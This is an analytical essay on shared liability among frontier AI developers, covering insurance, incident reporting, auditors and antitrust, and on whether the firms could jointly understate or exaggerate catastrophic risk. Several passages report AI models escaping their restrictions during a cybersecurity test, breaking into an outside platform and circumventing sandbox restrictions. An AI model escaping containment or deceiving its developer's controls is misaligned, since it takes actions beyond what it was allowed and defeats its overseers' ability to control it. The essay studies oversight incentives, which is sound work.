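Suppose Alder can spend 2 a year watching Birch, which reduces Birch's chance of an accident from 10 to 5 per cent. If there is an accident, Alder can report it and pay its joint share. If Alder keeps quiet and the insurer finds out, Alder loses everything it owns, worth 100.

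| Alder's joint share if it reports the accident | 50% chance that the insurer finds out anyway | 20% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | Reports, but does not watch | Reports, but does not watch |
| 45 | Watches and reports | Neither |
| 80 | Watches, but does not report | Neither |

Watching is worthwhile only if an accident would cost Alder at least 40, because watching prevents one accident every twenty years. Reporting is worthwhile only if the joint share is less than the average cost of keeping quiet, which is 50 in the middle column and 20 in the last. A share between 40 and 50 therefore makes both worthwhile when the chance of discovery is 50 per cent. No share can do this when the chance is below 40 per cent. A larger share would only make Alder hide the accident, and Alder has little reason to watch if it can hide accidents.

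More generally, suppose watching costs *c* and reduces the chance of an accident by *d*, the insurer discovers a hidden accident with probability *q*, and Alder owns *W*. A joint share *r* makes Alder both watch and report only if

*c*/*d* ≤ *r* ≤ *qW*.

The insurer can widen this range by raising *q*, so inspection makes joint liability more useful as well as making lies riskier. A reward for reporting does not help, because it makes an accident at Birch cheaper for Alder, or even profitable, and so weakens Alder's reason to prevent one.

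The insurer could instead make Birch pay more for its own accidents. Birch would then take more care without anyone watching it, and Alder could owe less. But Birch would also be willing to pay Alder more to keep an accident secret. If each firm owns 100 and would lose all of it after a failed cover-up, and the chance of discovery is 50 per cent, silence costs the pair 100 on average. With Alder's share at 45, the two would gain by hiding the accident together if Birch's bill were more than 55. The insurer would then have to hope that they cannot agree on a payment or don't trust each other to keep quiet.

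The EU damages directive also reduces some small firms' joint liability, but its purpose is to keep them in business. A small or medium-sized cartel member is liable only to its own customers if it had less than 5 per cent of the market and normal joint liability would ruin it. It loses this protection if it led the cartel, forced others to join or had broken competition law before. However, a firm that owes less for the others also has less reason to prevent their wrongdoing.

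Payments tied to results avoid part of this trade-off because members have no reports to coordinate, but firms cannot afford the surcharge that a rare disaster would require. An insurer can instead charge for something that happens more often. If low-risk firms fail 10 per cent of surprise pressure tests and high-risk firms fail 30 per cent, a surcharge of 30 per failed test separates the two groups as well as a surcharge of 3,000 per accident would if accidents were a hundred times rarer than failed tests.

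Firms may then prepare for the test instead of making the tank safer. Duflo and colleagues point out that plants in Gujarat knew when their auditors were coming and could have run their pollution controls only that day. Chassang and Ortner give the example of Volkswagen, whose software reduced a car's emissions during official tests but not in normal driving. Surprise visits make it harder for a chemical plant to prepare, but they would not have stopped Volkswagen, because its software responded to the test itself. A regulator would have had to measure the cars' emissions on the road.

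## What AI developers would gain by understating risk together

Ben Gil Friedman, a law student at the University of Pennsylvania, has proposed making frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable AI systems, jointly liable for one another's worst failures. The developers would also have to tell outsiders how dangerous their systems are. Whether they would gain by agreeing to give a low estimate of the danger depends on how the outsiders use it.

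### Making rivals pay

Friedman (2025) points out in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* that no developer could pay for a large enough disaster. Hurricane Katrina caused an estimated $125 billion of damage, and the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion. Limited liability leaves a company no financial reason to guard against damage that exceeds its assets. Friedman proposes that if a developer causes a catastrophe and cannot pay all the damages, every other frontier developer must help pay the rest. He bases this rule on state guaranty associations, through which American insurers cover the obligations of a competitor that fails.

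Each developer's share would depend on how risky it is. Friedman suggests estimating this from the computing power it uses, the number of parameters in its models and its revenue from AI. These figures are harder to fake than an opinion about danger, but they mostly measure size. A large developer that halved its risk through careful testing would owe the same share as before, unless the formula also included testing.

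In the strictest version, the others pay nothing until the responsible developer has run out of money. This *exhaustion threshold* works like an insurance deductible and discourages developers from taking risks that their rivals would pay for. But Friedman worries about bankrupting a company that may be close to a safety breakthrough, or whose assets a less scrupulous competitor might buy. The rule could instead take effect above a fixed sum, at some percentage of what the developer can pay, or when a public agency decides. The rivals' money could then be a loan to the developer.

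Friedman expects the developers to share safety tools, agree on audits, press one another to take care, and perhaps insure one another, as many large American law firms do. He argues that if the rule makes some developers more reckless, the others will have more reason to restrain them. His article discusses the danger of recklessness at length, but not the danger that the developers might agree to mislead everyone else.

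Suppose four developers can each pay $60 billion, and each has a 0.25 per cent chance a year of causing a catastrophe that does $400 billion of damage. If each is liable only for its own catastrophes, it loses $150 million a year on average. Under Friedman's rule, a catastrophe at any of the four takes everything all four can pay, so each loses about $600 million a year on average. Of that, $450 million comes from its rivals' mistakes, which gives it a strong reason to watch them.

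The formula for dividing the bill has no effect in this example, because the responsible developer pays its $60 billion and the remaining $340 billion is more than the other three own. Their shares matter only if the damage is between $60 billion and $240 billion, so a careful developer's smaller share doesn't reduce what it pays in the largest disasters.

No legislature appears to have enacted or formally proposed Friedman's rule by late 2026. Congress had yet to pass any federal AI law in mid-October, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the House of Representatives, would let the government halt the deployment of dangerous models, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026),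 a model bill for state legislatures, would make developers pay for catastrophic harm even without proof that they had been careless. But it would spread the cost only among the companies that developed the model, not across the industry. California's 2025 law on frontier AI instead limits the financial penalty to $1 million for an incident that kills more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage, according to Schwarcz and Wolff in a post for the Institute for Law & AI.

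Friedman acknowledges that his rule would achieve little if courts rarely held developers liable, which may be the case. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, reports that few precedents settle whether the developer or the user must pay when an AI system does harm. The Future of Life Institute (2026) complains that developers use contracts to push liability onto smaller companies. Developers that wanted to limit what they jointly pay could therefore dispute who was responsible, without saying anything false about the risk.

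### An insurer owned by the developers

In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) proposes that one specialised insurer, ideally a mutual (an insurer owned by its customers), cover a few major developers for the catastrophes that ordinary policies exclude. Insurers sometimes reduce accidents by auditing their customers, spreading good practice and paying for safety research. Competition can undermine this because an insurer may underprice a risk to win business. A single insurer would have no competitor to undercut.

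Trout doubts that the market will create such an insurer on its own, so he proposes a law that would require catastrophe cover and bar pure *captives*, which are insurers that a company sets up to insure itself. A developer with a captive would be describing its risk to its own subsidiary.

Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), an AI insurance startup. He states that the company did not fund his research, and in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) he adds that he finished it before he joined. He has since worked on the idea with AIUC's co-founders, Kvist and Dattani. Their joint paper, *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (2026), describes a mutual that would enforce standards, have developers review one another's incidents and pool their safety research. All three stand to gain if AI insurance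 grows. Schwarcz and Wolff doubt that liability insurers will price AI cover in a way that makes developers safer. Trout himself cites critics who found insurers helping customers to avoid liability by hiding information.

The four developers could not profit as a group by understating their risk to a mutual they owned. If they set premiums too low, they would have to make up the shortfall after a loss, as the New York employers did when their trusts failed. One developer could still understate its own risk at the others' expense, so the others would want to check its reports.

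However, the mutual's members would again gain from a low estimate of the risk if the mutual bought reinsurance (insurance for insurers) or if the government promised to pay claims that the mutual could not. If the mutual reviewed every incident, the developers who own it would also control some of the best evidence of the danger.

### Fifty million dollars of cover

At present, an insurer that believed a false figure would lose little, because it would have sold little cover. Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, first published in the Wall Street Journal, reports that Munich Re offers up to $50 million of cover for errors by AI models. Specialist insurers put the largest developers' potential liabilities in the tens or even hundreds of billions of dollars. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, says that developers would gladly buy billions of dollars of cover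 but that nobody sells it.

AIUC estimates that an AI catastrophe could cause about $100 billion in direct damage, two thousand times the Munich Re limit. Researchers from Anthropic and OpenAI helped write the report that contains this estimate, according to PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* (2026). Some people in the insurance industry think such warnings are exaggerated and serve to sell new policies.

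Anthropic has told investors much the same in its registration statement, the document a company files before selling shares to the public. National Law Review quotes Anthropic's warning that no single insurer, and possibly not even "the insurance industry in the aggregate", may have the capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Anthropic also warns that it may be unable to buy some AI cover on reasonable terms, or at all.

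Insurers particularly fear many claims arriving at once. An executive at the broker Aon thinks insurers could absorb a $400 million or $500 million loss at one company, according to AI Central's *The coverage gap*. But if thousands of businesses rely on one model, a single fault could hurt them all at the same time. Many insurers are therefore refusing to cover AI at all. By mid-2026, they had filed 2,369 exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies across 49 American states, as Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* reports.

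In Friedman's scheme, commercial insurance would raise the level of damage at which rivals start to pay. Because so little insurance is available, they would start to pay almost as soon as the responsible developer ran out of its own money.

### Who uses the figure

The four developers together have a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe each year. Suppose they know this but could agree to report 0.25 per cent. Four parties might use the figure: a regulator deciding what to require, an insurer setting a premium, a government promising to cover losses beyond what the developers can pay, and an official dividing a bill among the developers.

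Suppose the regulator will require more thorough testing if it knows the true figure, but not if it believes the low one. The tests would cost the four developers $1 billion a year in total and halve the chance of a catastrophe. That would prevent an average of $2 billion of damage a year, so the public should want the tests.

The developers compare the cost of testing with the damages that they themselves would otherwise pay.

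| What each developer can pay | Who pays for a catastrophe | What testing saves the four each year | Their joint gain from avoiding the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| $60 billion | Only the developer that caused it | $0.3 billion | $0.7 billion |
| $40 billion | All four | $0.8 billion | $0.2 billion |
| $60 billion | All four | $1.2 billion | −$0.2 billion |
| $100 billion | All four | $2 billion | −$1 billion |

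In general, if a rule costs the developers *c* and reduces the yearly chance of a catastrophe by *d*, and they would together pay *W* after a catastrophe, they gain by hiding the danger only if *c* is more than *dW*. Joint liability raises *W* from one developer's wealth to the combined wealth of all four. With $60 billion each, *W* is large enough that they want the regulator to know the truth.

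The developers would still need the regulator, or a binding agreement among themselves, because one that tested its systems alone would spend $250 million a year and save itself only $75 million. If all four test, each saves $300 million. This supports Friedman's hope that liable rivals would seek common safety rules. But it depends on the rules being cheap, and delaying a new model could cost far more than testing it. A delay that applies equally to all four would not let any of them overtake the others, but they might fall behind developers the rule does not cover.

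Developers that buy cover from an outside insurer have a simpler reason to lie, which is to lower their premiums. If premiums matched the average loss, $50 million of cover would cost $500,000 a year at the true risk figure and $125,000 at the false one. Saving $375,000 would hardly persuade a company worth billions to organise a conspiracy, but if insurers one day sold $10 billion of cover, the same lie would save $75 million a year.

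As with Alder and Birch, quiet years would not expose the understatement. The developers have a 90 per cent chance of going ten years without a catastrophe if the true figure is used, and a 98 per cent chance if the false one is. An insurer would learn faster from smaller, more frequent claims, but those may have different causes from a catastrophe.

Now suppose the government agrees to pay the $160 billion of damage that the four cannot, and charges them a fee equal to what it expects to pay on average. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, a 2024 paper on the government as insurer of last resort, proposes charging such fees and spending the money on safety research. If the government and the regulator rely on the same figure, the fee can reverse the developers' choice.

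| Average yearly cost to the four developers together | They tell the truth and must test | They understate the risk and avoid testing |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | $1 billion | Nothing |
| Damages they pay themselves | $1.2 billion | $2.4 billion |
| Total without the government's fee | $2.2 billion | $2.4 billion |
| Government's fee | $0.8 billion | $0.4 billion |
| Total with the fee | $3 billion | $2.8 billion |

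Without the fee, the developers save $0.2 billion a year by reporting their risk truthfully, but the fee reverses this, so they save the same amount by understating it. The government could avoid this by basing the fee on revenue instead of reported risk, but then careful developers would pay as much as careless ones of the same size.

Of the parties that rely on the developers' risk estimates, the government is also the least able to recover its money. It starts to pay only once the developers have nothing left, so the prospect of a later fine could not deter them from understating the risk. *Reinsuring AI* (Stetler, 2025) proposes compulsory private insurance, then an industry-run pool for recurring losses, with federal reinsurance for rare extreme events. Yearly claims would soon show whether developers had misled the pool, but claims on the federal reinsurance would be too rare to provide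 the same check, even though a false figure could cost the most there.

The official who divides a fixed bill has less to worry about, because the developers cannot reduce the total by all understating their scores.

| Who uses the figure | Do developers gain together from a low one? | Will losses expose it? | Could they pay for the lie afterwards? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Yes, if the rules cost more than the damages they would save | Perhaps not before a catastrophe | Probably, if it comes out before a catastrophe |
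| Insurer or reinsurer | Yes, but very little at today's limits | Small claims may | Yes, at today's limits |
| Government backstop | Yes, if its fee depends on reported risk | Only after the developers' money has run out | No |
| Official dividing a fixed bill | No | They do not need to, if the formula uses audited figures | Only up to what they own |

### What outsiders can check

A developer's account of its risk can include what its systems can do, what has nearly gone wrong, and how likely a catastrophe is. Outsiders can check some of these much better than others.

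Capability is the easiest to check, because an outsider with access to a model can test it. Some insurers already run simulations to estimate how often a model will make mistakes. Anthropic's draft federal bill would require outside evaluators to review each large developer and its models regularly, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The developers could pay the evaluators, but the payment could not depend on the result. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues argue in *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) that without outside access, secrecy about testing makes developers' safety claims hard to verify. A developer may also use a powerful model internally for months before any outsider sees it.

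Near-misses are harder to check because the developer's staff may be the only witnesses. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped their restrictions during a cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, so the incident had a victim outside the company. If staff stop an escaped model before it reaches anyone else, outsiders may never find out.

This gives the developers a reason to agree on how they report near-misses. Suppose near-misses happen a hundred times as often as catastrophes. The four developers should then have about ten in ten years if their true combined risk of catastrophe is 1 per cent a year, but only two or three if it is 0.25 per cent. An outsider with a full count could probably tell the difference. But if the developers reported only one near-miss in four, their record would match the lower figure. They might do this without lying outright,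 by agreeing on a narrow definition of a near-miss.

Governments have begun to ask for these reports. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, from the Institute for Law & AI, explains that the European Commission's non-binding guidance counts cybersecurity breaches among the serious incidents developers should report. In October 2026, an American task force on AI told developers to disclose incidents immediately or face unspecified consequences. A month later, its officials recommended that agencies limit regulatory action against developers for at least a year, because they thought the older policies discouraged companies from sharing information (Eastland, 2026, *White House Urges Easing Liability to Encourage AI Disclosure*). Such a limit makes regulatory action less likely when a developer admits a near-miss, but it doesn't prevent a higher insurance premium or anger from a competitor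 that shares the liability.

Nobody can check an estimate of the chance of catastrophe in the same way. Friedman cites a 2023 survey of more than 2,500 AI experts in which the median respondent put the chance of an extinction-level event at 5 per cent, and a tenth of respondents put it at 25 per cent or more. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of the field, puts it above 50 per cent. When sincere experts disagree this much, developers can agree on a method that produces a low estimate, and nobody can show that they do not believe the result.

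Developers could also agree not to test for dangers. Ramakrishnan, in an article on tort law and AI, points out that society relies on developers to discover the dangers of their own systems, so liability after the fact can have perverse effects. A developer that doesn't run a test has no worrying result to disclose. Such an agreement would be joint neglect rather than joint misreporting, but the principal would know just as little about the risks.

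Some proposals would get risk estimates from outsiders who lose money if they are wrong. Weil (2026), in *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, prefers compulsory insurance to auditors chosen by the developer, because an insurer risks its own capital on its assessment. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) recommends catastrophe bonds, whose buyers earn interest but lose their money if a specified disaster happens. Carpenter (2026), in *We Don’t Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, wants the government to have AI disasters priced in advance, as it has long required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks.

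These outsiders could estimate the damage from a given disaster without much help from developers. Estimating its likelihood would be harder, because much of the evidence is inside the companies. But they would not have to accept the companies' figures. An insurer that cannot verify a low figure can charge for a high one or refuse to sell, as many are now doing. A careful developer would then have a reason to let outsiders examine its evidence. A government that had already promised to pay would not give it that reason.

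### When exaggeration pays

Developers might also exaggerate the danger. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI companies to slow down and for permission to coordinate. Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American competition law, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulations and an antitrust exemption at the same time, because he thought they wanted to keep out new competitors. The Indian Express reports that he was giving a personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the smaller AI company Cohere, made a similar accusation, though he also has an interest because Cohere competes with the companies he was criticising.

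Whether developers gain from exaggerating risk depends on whom the resulting rules would bind. Suppose the tests cost each of the four developers $250 million a year, and new competitors would take $400 million a year from each. If the tests are too expensive for newcomers, each established developer nets $150 million a year from the rule, even if the danger is imaginary. If small companies are exempt, the rule costs each established developer $250 million a year and brings it no gain.

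Anthropic's draft bill looks more like the second case. The framework behind it would cover only companies with very large models and either AI revenue above $500 million a year or an AI research budget above $1 billion, so a new startup would not have to comply. The rules could still burden a challenger that had just passed those thresholds. The bill would also override some state laws, which large developers might want for other reasons. But Ferguson's suspicion fits this draft less well than it would fit a rule that applied to every company.

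Joint liability would give the established developers another reason to keep newcomers out. Suppose a startup that owns $1 billion has a 0.1 per cent chance a year of causing the same $400 billion catastrophe. Under Friedman's rule, its arrival would cost the other four $240 million a year on average. The startup's $1 billion would not reduce what they paid, because the damage would still exceed what all five could pay together. They would want to exclude it for the same reason Ghatak's safe borrowers avoided risky partners, and an outsider would struggle to tell this motive from a wish to avoid competition.

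Exaggeration can also help developers get the government to share their risk. RedState's *Are AI Companies Warning Us About AI, or Negotiating With Government?* (2026), an opinion article, suggests that the largest companies may be seeking a new relationship with government because one catastrophe could ruin them. The article gives no direct evidence, but some industry officials have openly asked for a federal backstop. A developer asking for one would emphasise how large the damage could be. Once the government had agreed and was setting its fee, the developer would benefit more from emphasising that such damage was unlikely.

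Developers have less cynical reasons to warn people. They may believe what they say, and they may want a safety rule that none of them could afford to follow alone, as in the testing example. A company that sells shares also has a legal reason to disclose serious risks, since investors may sue if it leaves them out. Anthropic's draft prospectus warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to a Reuters report cited in Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*.

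A warning is more convincing if it costs the company something. Telling investors that a disaster might be uninsurable should lower the price they will pay for the company's shares. But Anthropic's offering reportedly drew orders for six times as many shares as were available, so the warning may not have cost it much. RedState mentions the theory that such warnings work as advertising because they make the product sound powerful.

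Developers could also combine the two distortions, overstating the general risk to a legislature while understating their own to an insurer. They could say that AI is too dangerous for newcomers but safe in their own hands. These claims are consistent, so an outsider would have to compare what each developer had told different audiences about its own systems. Bloomberg Law quotes Anthropic's disclosure to investors that models have been seen "circumventing network and sandbox restrictions". An insurer could ask Anthropic how often its own models had done this and check the answer against what Anthropic had told regulators.

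## Whether AI developers could keep such an agreement

An insurer may notice when one developer contradicts itself, but it will find no contradiction if several developers have agreed on the same account. To hide most of their near-misses, the four developers in the earlier example would have to stick to that account for years while competing for the same customers and researchers. As of early December 2026, no public evidence shows that real developers have tried this.

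### A few firms that already meet

Private agreements are easiest to keep in small groups whose members deal with one another repeatedly, and frontier AI has only a handful of leading companies. These companies already have many occasions to discuss risk. Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft founded the Frontier Model Forum, which works on safety and industry standards. OpenAI and Anthropic ran a joint safety evaluation of their released models in 2025. In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House accord, a voluntary one-page document that commits them to meet regularly and develop common standards, according to Mondaq's *Trump’s AI Accord*.

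A regulator should want safety staff at rival developers to have some of these conversations, because staff who hear how a rival's model escaped can check whether their own could do the same. But staff who compare near-misses can also agree on which ones to disclose.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have been planning a more formal channel, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind suggested it in July, modelling it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves. A working group from the three companies met several times between July and mid-September, according to etnet's *【ＡＩ】Anthropic、OpenAI及Google擬合作成立AI產業安全標準機構* (2026). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) says the companies hoped to launch the body by the end of the year or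 early in 2027. No reliable report of a launch had appeared by 4 December.

The companies first wanted a body with federal oversight. As Stan (2026) explains in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, that plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration. The companies then decided to go ahead without the government. Their plan differs in this important way from FINRA, whose rules a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, must approve.

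The fullest account of the plan, also in Chinese, is 李 (2026), *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*. The authority would support outside testing of models before release and spell out how developers should carry out their existing safety promises. It would also write the rules for reporting incidents and certify the auditors.

Developers who controlled the reporting rules and the choice of auditors could understate risk together without a secret agreement. They could publish a narrow definition of a near-miss, follow it honestly and hire certified auditors to confirm that they had. No developer could betray the others, because there would be nothing to reveal, so this arrangement would probably last longer than any other way of understating risk together.

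The companies may well write a broad definition instead. They have said publicly that they want stricter safety standards, and each would like early warning of a rival's recklessness. But an insurer or regulator would be unwise to adopt their definition without first checking what it leaves out.

### Rivals and developers outside the group

A developer that exposed a competitor's near-miss might win some of that competitor's customers. Shared liability would weaken this motive, but only for companies in the liable group.

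Several such companies are already hostile to the leading group. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* reports that in September the head of Cohere accused the group of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. It also reports that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang publicly opposed the White House plan for a regulator. The new authority would probably leave Meta and many developers of open models out of its first round of assessments.

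These alliances also shift. Two months after its chief executive complained of a cartel, Cohere joined Anthropic, OpenAI and Mistral in signing the Paris call, a pledge to allow some independent testing and to report on dangerous systems. According to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, Google, Meta and the American and Chinese governments did not sign. AI developers might also struggle to keep a secret agreement, since they did not all sign this public one.

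A developer outside the agreement cannot read the other companies' incident logs, however, and its own honesty may count against it. Suppose a fifth developer runs similar systems and reports every near-miss. Over ten years, it might report two or three, while each of the four colluding developers reports fewer than one on average. An insurer could conclude that the four are hiding something, but it could as easily conclude that the fifth is four times as dangerous and charge it a higher premium. The fifth developer would then be tempted to adopt the narrow definition too, even if no one invited it to join the agreement.

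Foreign developers have the same difficulty, and regulators may also distrust their motives. For example, American regulators may suspect that a Chinese company warning them about American models mainly wants to slow down its competitors.

### Staff who resign and speak

A company can promise silence on behalf of its employees, but some of them may speak out anyway. In September, Jacob Coxon left Anthropic and warned that AI companies were "gambling with our lives". Days later, Bilal Chughtai, a former Google DeepMind researcher, wrote that AI could kill everyone and that time to prevent it might be running out. Fortune (2026) reports that other current and former employees of frontier AI companies, none of them executives, have donated to an institute that campaigns for independent safety audits.

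Suppose each person who knows of a hidden near-miss has a 2 per cent chance of revealing it each year, and they decide independently.

| People who know | Chance that nobody speaks in one year | Chance that nobody speaks in five years |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 82% | 36% |
| 50 | 36% | Less than 1% |
| 200 | 2% | Practically none |

An agreement among four companies to suppress incidents would probably involve dozens of people, including the engineers who stopped each escape and the managers who kept it out of the record. An engineer could expose an incident without knowing that the agreement existed. Even if shared liability made the companies prefer silence, most of these people would owe none of the bill and so might not share that preference. Employees who own shares are an exception.

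But Coxon and Chughtai warned about the general danger of AI, which their former employers also discuss in public. Their resignations show that some researchers will give up a good job to speak, but not how many would risk a lawsuit by disclosing a confidential incident. And an employee who thinks her company defines near-misses too narrowly can only offer her opinion, because she has no secret to reveal. Staff are therefore a much greater threat to an agreement to hide particular events than to an agreement on how to count them.

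### What developers must report

California's 2025 law on frontier AI requires large developers to publish their methods for managing catastrophic risks. They must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law forbids false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk but excuses those that were reasonable and made in good faith. A developer that used an optimistic method to estimate its risk could rely on that exception.

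The law also defines critical incidents narrowly. They include loss of control of a model that causes death or injury, and deception that a model uses to get around its developer's controls in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A break-in by AI agents that injures nobody might not qualify. Developers who wanted to leave such events out of their reports could all adopt the state's definition without having to agree on one themselves.

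New York's law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, and Illinois also has a law. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, published in the Washington Examiner, says that all three states require developers to publish a safety framework and disclose how they handle catastrophic risks, but leave them "grading their own homework". The article comes from Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent verification, but the criticism seems fair for the laws it describes.

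The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. Developers that signed its voluntary code of practice have also promised to report serious cybersecurity breaches within five days and, with some exceptions, to use independent evaluators. A developer that hid an incident from California might therefore also have to hide it from the EU, which uses a different definition and an earlier deadline.

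These laws protect some of the people who might speak up. California forbids large developers from punishing employees who work on the most serious risks when they report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law, and it requires an internal channel for anonymous reports. An engineer on another team who learns of a hidden escape may have to rely on more general laws, such as those in New York and Illinois that cover employees who disclose a substantial danger to the public. An EU directive protects people who report breaches of the AI Act.

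More duties may follow. On 18 November, California's governor published recommendations to widen incident reporting and require independent testing throughout a model's development, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). The state could also order a company to shut down a dangerous model in an emergency. A week earlier, Australia announced that it would require frontier developers to report incidents quickly and allow independent evaluation.

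Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) points out that the Australian announcement did not mention limits on how the government may use developers' reports. A separate government review recommended exploring protections for people who report incidents and near-misses. Developers who share liability would want to know whether such protections would also stop an insurer from using a report to raise everyone's premium.

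### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Outside auditors could find near-misses that developers don't report, unless the auditors depend on the developers for work, as they would in most current proposals. Weil examines plans in which governments license private verifiers that compete to certify developers. Each developer would typically choose and pay its own verifier, which gives the verifier a financial reason to be lenient.

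Suppose four developers have ten near-misses each, and one verifier counts all ten while another counts only two or three. A developer certified by the strict verifier would look about four times as risky as one certified by the lenient verifier, so it would pay more for insurance and might have to do more testing. All four would prefer the lenient verifier, and the strict one would go out of business or relax its standards. The developers would end up with the same low figures as if they had colluded, without communicating with each other.

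California enacted two laws in 2026, one creating a framework for independent verification organisations and the other a state register of AI auditors, with standards for their independence. Connecticut has begun a pilot that may approve up to five verifiers, whose certificates would help a developer defend itself in court. Giving certificates legal value makes lenient verifiers even more attractive to developers, so the certificates' reliability will depend heavily on how strictly the states supervise the verifiers they approve.

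The White House accord lets companies choose their own auditors. Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* sees this as an advantage, because the government does not have to license auditors and companies can adapt as the technology changes. But the accord does not specify what an auditor must test. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that in December the six signatories agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month and to aim for an independent board committee to review their compliance by 31 January 2027. Companies rushing to hire an auditor by the end of December may choose one they already know.

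A state could instead assign its registered AI auditors at random and pay them from a central fund, as the researchers in Gujarat did with pollution auditors. It would need enough auditors to do this, and enough engineers of its own to repeat some of the auditors' tests.

Amodei has proposed closer inspection, in which organisations such as METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, would place people inside the developers with access much like an employee's. The law firm Holland & Knight says that Anthropic has committed to this unilaterally, and compares it to the way bank supervisors work inside large banks. An embedded evaluator could learn of an escape that staff stopped before it reached anyone else. If the same organisation worked inside all four developers, it could also notice that each was leaving out the same kind of event.

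The developers would still decide whom to admit and could presumably withdraw a voluntary invitation. There are also few qualified evaluators, and the new standards authority may want to recruit some of them. 李 names METR's founder, Beth Barnes, among the people the companies had considered as scientific advisers to the authority, though the companies had not yet approached all of them. An evaluator whose head advised the body that certifies evaluators would have a conflict of interest, even if its staff were honest.

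### Safety talks and antitrust law

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements under the *rule of reason*, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. They treat others, such as price fixing, as illegal *per se* and condemn them without hearing any justification. Agreements among competitors to limit output usually fall into this second category.

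When Amodei called for a slowdown on 12 September, he asked the government to help developers coordinate, or at least to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption before starting work that would give the public more confidence (Scripps News, 2026).

The two may have been thinking of different activities. Each company can let in evaluators without an agreement with its competitors, and exchanging safety research is fairly easy to defend. Amodei also wants developers to agree on limits to training, which is much closer to an agreement to restrict output. OpenAI moved in that direction in November, when its chief scientist proposed common limits that developers would promise not to cross until they could better understand and monitor their models, according to Asianet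 Newsable's *After Blockbuster Anthropic IPO, OpenAI Wants AI Rivals To Agree*. Altman said he hoped the field could agree on them.

*Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) explains why such an agreement is legally dangerous. A developer that pauses alone makes no agreement and takes little antitrust risk, but it may lose its lead. A joint pause works better if developers commit to it, notify one another when a model fails a test, verify compliance and punish anyone who breaks the agreement. These features would also help a plaintiff prove that an unlawful agreement existed. Developers could instead sign separate contracts with one auditor, who would tell them when to pause. Felstead thinks this would be easier to defend, but one developer's failed test would still hold back another's products.

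A court might not accept safety as a defense. In 1978, the US Supreme Court rejected an engineering association's argument that competitive bidding would endanger the public. AI developers could reply that a catastrophe would mostly hurt people who never bought their products, so customers' interest in faster progress should not decide the matter. Felstead accepts that a court might be more sympathetic to the developers, but doubts that a company's lawyers would want to spend years testing this.

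Four paying subscribers have already sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), accusing them of an illegal pact to slow AI development. They filed the case in California on 18 September, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI face lawsuit claiming AI slowdown harms subscribers* (2026). The subscribers say the pact would make their subscriptions less valuable, and they want to represent other customers across the country. They point out that Altman, Elon Musk and Hassabis all endorsed Amodei's proposal on the day he published it, and they cite a July statement in which senior employees of several companies described the pressure not to slow down alone.

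Public support for an essay is weak evidence of a contract. The plaintiffs would have a stronger case if they could show that the companies had agreed on what each would do, perhaps in the meetings that began in July. In November, a federal judge refused to separate SpaceXAI from the case (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*). By early December, no ruling had been reported on whether the companies had agreed to anything.

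The plaintiffs object to too much caution, not to hidden risks. But if the case reaches discovery, they may learn what the companies told one another about safety. Historians learned much of what they know about the vinyl chloride makers from documents obtained through lawsuits.

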